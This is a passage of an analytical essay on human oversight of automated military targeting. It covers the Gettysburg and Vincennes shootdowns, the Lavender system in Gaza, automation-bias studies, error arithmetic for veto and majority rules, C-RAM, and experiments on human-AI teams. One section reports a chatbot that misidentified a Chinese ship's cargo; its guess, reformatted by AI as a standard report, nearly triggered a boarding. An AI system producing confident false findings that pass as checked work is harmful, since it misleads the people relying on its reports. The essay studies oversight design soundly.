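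According to the report, "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly. These probably included their speed and course. The first jet was flying at 300 knots, slow for a cruise missile, and was lined up to land on the carrier. Investigators also criticised people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025).

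The investigators were hardest on the captain and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They judged it against all the information available to him, while accepting that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had left him with a poor grasp of the situation. That is a severe standard for one person with about a minute to decide. A missile flying at 280 metres per second covers 30 kilometres in under two minutes, so a captain who pauses to question his watch team and call the carrier may use up most of the time he has to defend the ship. The investigators also found that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. That finding is easier to accept, because the carrier's staff knew where their own jets were.

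The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failures contributed to the incident, which is hard to reconcile with its own mention of the IFF malfunction. It may have meant that the problem was in the software. A Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the fleet. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the system that connects such ships' radars, displays and weapons, and has started 15 training initiatives.

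More than 30 American warships took part in the fighting. If many of them had the same fault and only one shot down a friendly jet, other crews may have caught the error many times, or the fault may rarely have mattered. Business Insider reports that early in the Gettysburg's deployment, the Navy had found "significant degradation" in how well the ship shared and matched tracks with other units. The Navy therefore had reason to doubt the ship's track data months before the shootdown.

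### USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, another Aegis cruiser, USS Vincennes, shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. This time the system had the right data. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found from the ship's recordings that the airliner had been climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian IFF code. The crew told their captain it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, and some reported that it was descending towards the ship.

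The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the captain had a little under four minutes between learning of the aircraft and firing. The operator who reported a military IFF code had probably left his equipment querying the area around the airport, which Iran's air force also used, and picked up a reply from another aircraft there. Once the crew expected an F-14, they seem to have interpreted later readings to fit that belief. Fogarty thought that stress, concentration on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part in the incident.

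One officer on the Vincennes suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was following the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. So a person could reach the right answer from the available data in the same few minutes.

A program that fired only at descending aircraft, or held fire on aircraft sending a civilian code, would probably have spared flight 655. A similar program on the Gettysburg would have received no IFF reply, so whether it fired would have depended on its rule for unknown objects. Taking people out would have helped on the Vincennes because the machine was right, but nobody can guarantee that the machine will be right in a given engagement.

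The displays also contributed to the error. The ship's large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small readout. Fogarty recommended looking into a display that showed this directly. If the crew had seen the word "climbing" next to the symbol, they would have been more likely to question the report of an attacking fighter.

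### Automation bias and vigilance

Psychologists have studied lapses in attention since the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force noticed that radar operators missed submarines late in their shifts. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. They missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than 25 percent after that. Trying hard doesn't prevent the decline, because attention fades when almost nothing happens.

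A more accurate machine makes fewer errors, but people are more likely to miss each one because errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did.

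If the same rates applied to a weapon's operator, a machine that was wrong half the time would make 500 wrong nominations in 1,000, and the operator would miss 35 of them. A machine that was wrong 1 percent of the time would make 10, and the operator would miss 3. The better machine would still lead to fewer wrong shots, but the operator would catch only 70 percent of its errors, down from 93 percent. An army that assumed its operators would still catch 93 percent after an upgrade would expect fewer than one wrong shot per 1,000 nominations and get three.

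People also notice less when they are doing other work at the same time. In a 1993 experiment on what they called automation-induced complacency, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people monitor an automated system for failures while doing other tasks in a flight simulation. People caught about a third of the failures when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 80 percent when it kept varying. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all of them. An air-defence crew in battle is much closer to the people doing several tasks.

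Automation bias causes two kinds of error. A person makes an omission error by failing to act because the machine gave no warning, and a commission error by following advice that other evidence contradicts. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students for both in a simulated cockpit. Participants responded correctly to 97 percent of a set of events without an aid, but to 59 percent with a usually reliable aid that failed to announce those events. When the aid gave wrong advice, participants followed it about 65 percent of the time, although they had been told that the instruments contradicting it were completely reliable.

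The participants were students, and nobody's life was at stake. But in a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that practice alone does not overcome complacency, and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias, which also affects teams.

The Gettysburg fits this research only in part. Trusting a screen that lacked IFF replies resembles an omission error, because the crew took the absence of a friendly symbol as information. But they were exhausted or hurried more than bored, and the machine did not recommend firing. On the Vincennes, the crew trusted each other's spoken reports over what the machine recorded, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias. Making operators more sceptical of their equipment therefore won't prevent every human error, and it would have made the problem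 on the Vincennes worse.

### Brief approvals in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that the army knew from a sample that about one in ten of its identifications was wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

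Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or a working week for five officers. At two hours each, it would take 74,000 hours, or a year's work for about 37 officers. An army at war could manage the longer check, but it would greatly slow the supply of targets.

If the reported error rate was right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. Checking the target's sex could catch some of these errors, such as a woman using a phone that had belonged to a militant, but even a careful officer could not identify a male civilian this way. The check was reportedly rushed, but looking only at the target's sex limited it more than the lack of time did.

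The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts can be partly true, since an army can have such a rule while officers under pressure skip most of the work. Neither side has published records of how long the reviews took or how many targets the reviewers rejected, which would do much to settle the matter. Abraham's account is serious evidence because it rests on people who said they took part, but outsiders can't check their figures.

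### A false report about a Chinese ship

An error can also enter long before anyone has to approve an attack. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The account comes from *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026), which cites four unnamed people familiar with the episode.

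According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence connected with a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

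Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. According to CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials looked into the report more closely "only just before the planned operation". They discovered the chatbot's role in it and called the operation off. One source described the report as "entirely false", although CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

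The plan was to board the ship, but the approval step is much the same as for sinking it. The people planning the operation had more time than the Gettysburg's crew, because a cargo ship can't go far in an hour, and they evidently had the authority to stop. For most of the episode they had no reason for doubt, because the second use of AI had given a chatbot's guess the same layout as a finding that analysts had checked. Officials found the error when they went back to the underlying intelligence, which gave them separate information.

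CNN has not reported what prompted them to look. It may have been the danger of a clash with China, in which case the same error about a small, unimportant boat might have gone through. If a label had shown that a chatbot identified the cargo, the report's first reader might have checked it. CNN found that different parts of the military use different AI systems, with no single standard for verifying their output.

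All the published versions rely on one CNN story. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command did not immediately respond to questions about it. The details could change if the military publishes an account. If the story is broadly right, a human check stopped a serious mistake almost at the last possible moment.

### Remove the check or redesign it

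People cite such cases both for and against keeping humans in the loop. Albergotti's sources, for example, blamed humans and not AI for the strike on the school at Minab. If people are the weak part, it may be better to remove them from the loop, but if they had poor tools and too little time, an army could fix those problems instead.

The argument for removing the human is that a check which catches nothing still slows the weapon, so more real targets get through, and ties up a crew. The check may also make the machine worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require, and that the promise of oversight helps institutions justify using flawed systems. He was writing about government decisions in general, but a weapons developer who expects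 an operator to catch the remaining errors also has less reason to remove them.

Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable and that any human oversight of it works. This is a reason to test the oversight, not to let the machine act alone. Removing an ineffective operator from the Gettysburg would have left the faulty IFF in place.

The argument for redesign is that many of the missing conditions are cheap to supply. Some improvements follow directly from the cases:

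- Displays could show the state of the equipment as well as the target. "Unknown, IFF unreliable since 21:00" tells a new watch far more than "unknown".
- A watch could be unable to take over until it has acknowledged a list of current faults.
- Reports could state which findings came from AI and whether anyone has compared them with the original intelligence.
- Anyone who hears a credible friendly-fire call could have the authority to stop all firing at once, without waiting for a senior officer to work out what happened.

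Training can help if it shows people the system failing. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people diagnose faults in a simulated industrial system with help from an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail, though they still did not check everything. The experiment was small, but it suggests that practice in catching the software's known mistakes might have helped the Patriot crews, who never got any.

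Taking more time is the most reliable remedy where it is possible, as it was for the building in Minab and, up to a point, for the Chinese ship. For a ship's crew, that means finding out beforehand which aircraft are due back and what is broken. But slowing everything down can help the enemy. Shukla reports that after the Gettysburg shootdown the Navy sharply reduced flying and tightened its air-defence procedures, which may have given the Houthis an advantage.

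An army can test whether a particular check works by planting wrong targets among the real ones in exercises and counting how many the operators refuse, much as researchers do in controlled trials of AI advice. Airport security services insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images to test their screeners, which also keeps the screeners used to finding something. Requiring the operators' approval is worth some delay if they refuse nine planted errors in ten. If they refuse none even after better training and displays, the requirement adds only delay, and the army would do better to spend the crew's time on preparation and on stopping the weapon.

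## The arithmetic of combining human and machine judgment

Scharre claims that a person and a machine together make fewer targeting errors than either would alone. He compares this to chess, where he says the best players in the world in 2016 were teams of people and computers, though that may no longer be true.

### What happened to the chess teams

In the team chess that Scharre describes, programs check for blunders and missed chances. The person handles strategy, points the programs towards promising moves and decides what to do when two programs give different answers. The largest such tournaments were a series of eight between 2005 and 2008, which the computer scientist Kenneth Regan studied in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*.

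Scharre took much of this from the economist Tyler Cowen, who returned to the subject in *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024). Cowen wrote that the person had usually helped by choosing between programs rather than by judging positions. Then the programs became so strong that choosing between them stopped helping. By 2024, switching between programs that work on different principles helped again, but another program now does the switching.

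Correspondence chess ought to suit human partners best, because players have days to think and may consult computers. Its 33rd world championship final, played from November 2022 to August 2025, produced 126 draws in 136 games. The other ten games were wins only because one player had died, according to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025). Ten players shared the title. By contrast, Hans Berliner won the fifth championship in the 1960s with twelve more wins than losses, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* by the correspondence champion Jon Edwards.

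The draws don't prove that people add nothing, because if perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, two very strong teams will draw whether or not their human members helped. In the LessWrong discussion *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a former tournament player argues that people can still find a mistake in a published opening and steer an opponent into it, but warns that this takes a lot of time.

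Chess also differs from targeting in a way that supports Scharre's argument. Both partners see the whole board, so the person has no information about the position that the program lacks. Petrov knew how a nuclear war would probably start, which was information his warning system lacked. The history of chess therefore suggests that a person stops adding much when both partners judge the same information and the machine becomes far better at it, but it is a poor guide to cases where the person has information of their own.

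### The veto rule

A person who approves each shot can usually only accept or refuse the machine's choice of target. Under this veto rule, the weapon fires only if the machine selects a target and the person approves it.

Suppose a machine wrongly marks 2 percent of friendly tracks (moving objects that its sensors follow) as hostile, and a person working alone would wrongly mark 5 percent. Out of 10,000 friendly tracks, the machine marks 200 as hostile. If the person's errors are independent of the machine's, the person will also be wrong about 5 percent of those 200, so the weapon attacks 10 friendly tracks, or 0.1 percent of the 10,000.

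But if the person accepts 60 percent of the machine's errors, the weapon attacks 120 friendly tracks, or 1.2 percent. That is fewer than the 200 it would attack with the machine alone, but twelve times as many as if the errors were independent. The person might accept so many errors because the same misleading picture leads both to the same mistake, or because the person defers to the machine.

The veto also increases the number of real targets missed. Suppose the machine misses 5 percent of real targets and the person wrongly refuses 10 percent. Of 1,000 real targets, the machine nominates 950 and the person approves 855 of those, so together they miss 14.5 percent. The figure would be lower if they tended to miss the same targets, but it could not fall below the person's own 10 percent.

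Other rules are possible. Every row of the table assumes independent errors, and the last row adds a second person with the same error rates as the first.

| Rule | Friendly tracks attacked | Real targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 2% | 5% |
| Person alone | 5% | 10% |
| Fire only if both agree | 0.1% | 14.5% |
| Fire if either says hostile | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| Fire if two out of three agree | 0.4% | 1.9% |

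The two-out-of-three rule beats the machine on both kinds of error, which neither of the two-member rules does. *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule* (1998), by the psychologist Robert Sorkin and colleagues, reported experiments in which groups of five or seven people decided whether a noisy display contained a signal. The groups did best when a simple majority was enough and worse as the rule became stricter. A veto is the strictest rule, since one refusal is enough to stop an attack. An army might still accept a veto if hitting a friend is much worse than missing an enemy. It could also look for a third opinion, perhaps from another sensor, but that takes time and helps much less if the third opinion repeats the errors of the first two.

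### When the pair does worse than the person

A person who can only veto the machine's targets can't raise friendly fire above the machine's own rate. But the two together can still attack more friendly tracks than the person would alone. For example, a person working alone might attack 5 percent of friendly tracks. If the machine wrongly marks 10 percent of them as targets and the person accepts 80 percent of those errors, the weapon attacks 8 percent.

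A shared misleading picture can't explain this result by itself. A person uninfluenced by the machine would approve attacks on at most the same 5 percent of friendly tracks as before, so at least three of the eight percentage points must come from attacks the person approved only because of the machine's advice.

With this machine, the pair does worse than the person alone if the person accepts more than half of the machine's errors. With the machine that errs on only 2 percent, the pair would cause less friendly fire than the person alone even if the person approved everything. Too much trust therefore does the most damage when the machine is poor. An army can't tell whether a pair does worse than the person alone unless it also tests the person without the machine.

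### Rare targets

As in the tank and tractor example, the share of nominations that are wrong depends on how many of the tracks are friendly. Suppose 1,000 tracks appear on a quiet day, 990 friendly and 10 hostile. A machine that nominates 2 percent of friendly tracks and 95 percent of hostile ones would nominate about 20 friendly tracks and 9 or 10 hostile ones. About two thirds of its nominations would be wrong, even though it would classify about 98 percent of all tracks correctly.

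If the person's errors are independent of the machine's, the pair attacks about one friendly track and eight or nine hostile ones. If the person accepts 60 percent of the machine's errors, the pair attacks about 12 friendly tracks, and more than half of the approved shots are still wrong.

The proportions also determine whether the veto is worth its price. Compare the quiet day with a raid in which there are 100 friendly and 100 hostile tracks, again with independent errors:

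| | Attacks on friendly tracks that the person prevents | Real targets that the person wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 19 | 1 |
| Raid | 2 | 9 or 10 |

An operator who applies the same standard in both situations does a lot of good on the quiet day but may do more harm than good in the raid. An operator who knows which situation they are in should demand more evidence before approving a shot on the quiet day than during the raid. A machine keeps the same threshold unless somebody has programmed it to adjust.

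### Better judgement or just more caution?

A human-machine pair that shoots at fewer friends but misses more enemies may only be more cautious, not better at telling them apart. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics, provides a way to separately measure caution and the ability to tell friend from enemy, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains.

A judge's impression of how hostile an object is can be modelled as a number. Hostile objects score higher on average than friendly ones, but scores vary within each group, so the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread (the standard deviation) within each group. A judge with a d′ of 0 is guessing. If friendly and hostile objects are equally common and the judge favours neither answer, a judge with a d′ of 1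 is right about 69 percent of the time, and one with a d′ of 2 about 84 percent.

If a human judge sets a higher threshold for calling an object hostile, they will raise fewer false alarms but miss more hostile objects, as a recognition program would. Their d′, which measures how well they can tell hostile objects from others, stays the same because the two groups overlap as much as before.

A machine with a 2 percent false rate and 95 percent detection has a d′ of about 3.7, if its scores follow the usual bell curves. This allows a fairer test of the person's contribution. Instead of adding a person, the army could raise the machine's threshold until it attacked just as few friendly tracks as the pair does:

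- If the person accepts 60 percent of the machine's errors, the pair attacks 1.2 percent of friendly tracks and misses 14.5 percent of real targets. The stricter machine would miss only about 7.5 percent.
- If the person's errors are independent, the pair attacks 0.1 percent of friendly tracks and again misses 14.5 percent of real targets. The stricter machine would miss about 27 percent.

In the first case the person reduces friendly fire, but the army could get the same reduction, and lose fewer real targets, by changing a setting on the machine. In the second case the person contributes something that no setting can. An operator who trusts the machine that much would probably refuse fewer real targets than I have assumed for a careful operator. To match the stricter machine, though, they would have to refuse fewer than about 3 percent of the real targets nominated to them.

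The comparison assumes that scores follow bell curves, but real programs also make confident mistakes. A stricter threshold would not have ruled out the combine harvester that scored 0.9 as a tank, whereas a person with a clear picture would have. An army should still check what a stricter threshold would have achieved before crediting the operator.

### How much a second judge can add

A veto uses only a yes or no from each judge. In principle a team can do better if each member also reports how sure they are. Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, a report for the US Air Force, gives a formula for the best result any team could achieve. For two equally good judges it reduces to:

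Combined d′ = d′ × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two judges' errors. It is 0 if knowing one judge's error doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if they always err in the same direction by the same amount.

The formula follows from adding the two judges' impressions. This doubles the distance between the friendly and hostile averages, but the random variation less than doubles, because one judge's error sometimes cancels the other's. If the errors are independent, the variation grows by a factor of √2, so sensitivity rises by a factor of 2/√2, or about 1.41. The gain is smaller when the errors tend to coincide, because they cancel less.

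For two judges who each have a d′ of 2:

| Correlation (ρ) | Combined d′ | Wrong answers, if friends and enemies are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 12% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 16%, the same as one judge |

An independent second judge halves the errors, while one whose errors correlate at 0.5 with the first judge's removes less than a quarter of them. By Sorkin's general formula, even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation could not exceed a d′ of 2.83, which two independent judges reach.

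These are upper limits. Two independent judges with a d′ of 2 who only say yes or no, and fire only if both say yes, reach about 2.5 if neither leans towards either answer. To reach the limit, judges of unequal skill also have to weigh each other's opinions correctly. If a machine has a d′ of 4 and a person a d′ of 1, with independent errors, the best weighting gives 4.12, slightly better than the machine alone. Equal weighting gives 3.54, which is worse than the machine alone. The same may have happened to human chess players as their programs improved, with the players having less and less to add and doing more harm when they overruled the program.

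People also find it hard to allow for correlated errors. Sorkin showed volunteers a noisy display, followed by estimates from groups of simulated advisers. The volunteers gave slightly too much weight to groups whose members were individually accurate and tended to agree, even when another group provided just as much information overall. A commander who hears several units report the same missile has to make a similar judgment.

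Defense.info's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* blames the loss of the F-15Es over Kuwait on friendly aircraft not appearing on every defender's picture of the sky. It concludes that the shootdown "was not operator error", which is too confident while the cause remains unpublished. But an aircraft missing from the picture would mislead both a machine and a person who relied on it.

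The commentary recommends the Integrated Battle Command System, which merges data from many sensors into one picture. That should make each judge more accurate, but it may also make their errors more correlated. If it raised each judge's d′ from 2 to 2.5 and the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.8, the best combined d′ would fall from 2.83 to 2.64. If it raised each judge's d′ to 3 with the same increase in correlation, the best combined d′ would rise to 3.16.

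### Two safeguards against hitting an aircraft

C-RAM, a defence against rockets and mortar rounds, has two safeguards for friendly aircraft: automatic no-fire sectors, which can move with the aircraft, and an operator who confirms each target. The Pentagon's test office wrote in its fiscal year 2006 assessment, *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, that the system should destroy incoming fire without "collateral damage or aircraft fratricide".

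The no-fire sector and the human operator can fail for different reasons, and neither failure causes the other. The no-fire sector fails if the system doesn't know where an aircraft is. In Iraq, separate Sentinel radars helped to clear the airspace, according to retired Colonel David Shank in Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Defensive Fires in Afghanistan* (2021), so an error in the radars that track mortar rounds need not hide a helicopter. The operator may fail through haste, fatigue or inattention. DVIDS's *Soldiers Scan Skies for Mortars, Rockets* (2009) describes an operator in Iraq who watched for months with nothing happening and then had seconds to react.

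They can also fail together if the operator looks for aircraft on the same screen that the software uses. Suppose the sector fails for one aircraft in 100 that enter the line of fire, and the operator overlooks one aircraft in five. If these failures are independent, both safeguards fail for one aircraft in 500. But if half of the sector's failures occur because the aircraft is missing from the screen, where the operator can't see it either, both fail for about one in 170. A flight schedule or a call from the control tower would help the operator catch the missing aircraft. *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars* (Martin, 2007) lists the gun's infrared camera as a means of identifying targets by eye, which might also help if the operator has time to look.

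Refusing to fire is also less dangerous with C-RAM than with many weapons, since C-RAM sounds an alarm that gives soldiers a few seconds to take cover (Kenney, 2012, *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*). The alarm can use a lower threshold than the gun, because a false alarm only makes people take cover unnecessarily.

### When seconds matter more

Waiting for a person is worthwhile if the wrong shots it prevents would do more harm than the real threats it lets through. Suppose one in every 1,000 targets a C-RAM system nominates is a friendly aircraft, the operator catches 80 percent of these mistakes, and waiting lets 20 percent of the incoming rounds land. Over 1,000 nominations, waiting saves 0.8 aircraft on average and lets about 200 rounds land. It therefore makes sense only if hitting an aircraft is at least 250 times as bad as letting one round land.

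At an air base it could well be. Many mortar rounds hit empty ground, and the alarm has already sent people to shelter. If a round that lands kills 0.01 people on average, the delay leads to two deaths. If each aircraft carries ten people, the operator saves eight lives.

The balance changes when many rounds arrive at once. Suppose six are incoming, and an operator needs four seconds to check each one but has only ten seconds before it is too late to fire. The operator can approve firing at two, and the other four get through. The crew could approve firing at the whole salvo with one button, but they would then be judging the attack as a whole instead of checking each object in it.

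Preparation can recover some of the lost time. Shank said that C-RAM had many false alarms early on, but crews studied where the enemy usually fired from and could then engage manually without waiting for a second sensor to confirm the attack. At Basra, insurgents fired rockets between eight and ten in the evening every Thursday for five weeks. A warning at nine on a Thursday evening was therefore much more likely to be real than one on a Monday morning, and an operator who knew this needed less evidence to confirm it.

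The gun came from the Navy, and Martin reports that the land and sea mounts share 99.9 percent of their hardware. Both can operate with or without a person in the loop. The case for letting the gun fire by itself is stronger on a ship, because the crew can't take shelter elsewhere and a single missile may kill dozens of them. If each missile that got through killed 20 sailors on average, the delay that caused two deaths at the air base would cause 4,000, and the operator would still save only eight lives.

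## What experiments show about mixed teams

A mixed team is a person and a machine that both contribute to one targeting decision. The arithmetic shows what such a team could achieve, but its actual performance depends on how people use the machine's advice. Experiments on many kinds of task count against Scharre's claim that the team beats both of its members. On average, the team does better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the two does better alone. Fewer experiments have tested targeting itself, and most of those don't compare the team with both the person alone and the machine alone.

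### The comparison that matters

Suppose people misidentify 20 aircraft in 100, a machine misidentifies 5, and people using the machine misidentify 10. The manufacturer could truthfully say that its product halves human error, but the army would make fewer mistakes if it let the machine decide alone.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe three increasingly demanding standards for human oversight: taking over when a system fails, catching its errors, and performing better with it than either human or system could alone. Stopping a malfunctioning gun after one bad shot meets the first standard, but Scharre's claim about teams requires the third. Gaube and colleagues also warn that oversight can itself introduce errors.

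### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the team. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. A g of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium. A positive g means the team did better.

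| Team compared with | Average g |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better partner, all tasks | −0.23 |
| The better partner, choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| The better partner, creating something such as a text or image | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |
| The better partner, when that was the person | +0.46 |
| The better partner, when that was the AI | −0.54 |

Deciding whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile is a choice among fixed options, the kind of task in which teams did worse than the better partner alone. The last two rows show the more important difference. Teams did better than either partner alone when the person was stronger, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

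One group of researchers found both patterns in experiments with the same design and the same AI accuracy. In sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the team 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI again 73 percent and the team 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. People who do little better than guessing on the reviews can't tell good advice from bad, so they overrule the machine in the wrong cases.

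These results weaken the practical case in the long run, because as recognition programs improve, more targeting tasks will be of the kind where adding a person lowered the score. The case is stronger for unfamiliar scenes, where a program may lose much of its accuracy and the person may again perform better.

Vaccaro and colleagues' method is slightly unfair to teams because it compares each team with whichever partner scored higher, and when the partners are nearly equal, the higher score is partly luck. This matters less where one partner is clearly stronger. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so an average of −0.23 doesn't predict how a particular air-defence crew will do. In more than 95 percent of the systems, though, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which resembles how many weapons work.

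### Separate information and separate errors

Newer medical studies help explain why some teams succeed. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested professional radiologists with and without AI predictions, and with and without patient information that the AI didn't have. The extra information improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI predictions did not.

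The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own reading of the same picture. The second mistake would be dangerous in a firing loop, where the operator and the software often judge the same picture.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a more successful combination of people and AI. Researchers pooled over 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI systems made in more than 2,100 realistic written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than people or AI systems alone, because the two tended to make different errors.

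These doctors made their diagnoses without seeing the AI's, and the researchers combined the answers afterwards. An operator who sees the AI's label before deciding whether to accept it may be influenced by it. The pooling result shows that people still have something to contribute, but asking them to approve the AI's labels may be a poor way to use their judgement.

### Advice from a robot that was guessing

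In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues had 558 people play the operator of an armed drone. The first experiment used 135 university students in a laboratory, and the second used 423 people online.

Each trial began with eight aerial pictures, each shown for about two thirds of a second and marked as either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot gave its own answer, and the participant could then change theirs before choosing whether to fire. To encourage participants to take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

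| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72% | 65% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a university press release, gives the result in round numbers, as a fall in accuracy from about 70 percent to about 50. The lower figure covers only the half of trials in which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, participants kept their answers about 98 percent of the time, so accuracy over all trials fell to very roughly 63 percent for the students and 53 percent for the online group.

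The robot's advice was random. It had told participants that it could be wrong, but not that it was guessing, and nobody learned during the task which answers were right. The experiment therefore measures misplaced trust and can't show what a machine that gave good advice would add.

As a rough calculation, suppose a student who is right 72 percent of the time works with a machine that is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 32 targets in 100, and the machine will be right about 25 of those. If the student defers to the machine in 58 percent of disagreements, as in the experiment, the pair will be right about 82 percent of the time. Deferring that often, which sharply lowered the students' accuracy in the experiment, would here raise it by ten points, but the pair would still do worse than the machine alone.

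Participants were less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round, so bad advice was more likely to make them spare an enemy than attack a civilian. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people changed their answers in 68 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65 percent of disagreements with a machine that displayed its answer in a text box, so a plain screen in a control station could be almost as persuasive as a humanoid.

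### Friend or foe in nine countries

In the largest targeting experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wingtips and tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

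They then usually received advice, which the survey attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. It described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. People changed their answers 23 percent of the time after seeing the advice. Those who knew least about AI changed their answers on the AI's advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent of the time for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent for those who knew most.

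Horowitz and Kahn also decided at random whether the advice would be right, so the "AI" had no real error rate to compare with a team's. On average, participants got only 2.65 of five practice aircraft right, hardly better than guessing, so it was reasonable for them to change their answers at someone else's suggestion.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Both table rows on wrong advice cover only the easier aircraft, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

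| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, out of all trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, out of trials where the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the matched public group barely distinguished between the two. This is encouraging for training, but the experiment can't show that training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, fewer than half of those invited took part, and AI chatbots became common in the three years between the two surveys.

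Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and they treat this as algorithm aversion, an unjustified distrust of machines. The number of trials suggests a less worrying explanation. With 236 cadets, five easier aircraft each and AI advice in four cases out of nine, there should be about 524 trials, close to the 516 they analysed. So they seem to have included trials in which cadets were already right and the AI agreed with them, where keeping the same answer isn't a rejection of advice.

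The cadets' use of advice looks better if those confirmations are excluded. If half the advice was right and the cadets were as accurate as in practice, the AI's advice would have corrected a real mistake about 59 times and contradicted a right answer about 199 times. The published counts would then mean the cadets accepted about half of the useful corrections and a tenth of the harmful ones. The practice rounds were easier, so the cadets probably accepted a somewhat smaller share of the useful corrections. Even so, they could often tell good advice from bad, which a person approving a weapon's targets has to do.

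### Older studies of imperfect aids

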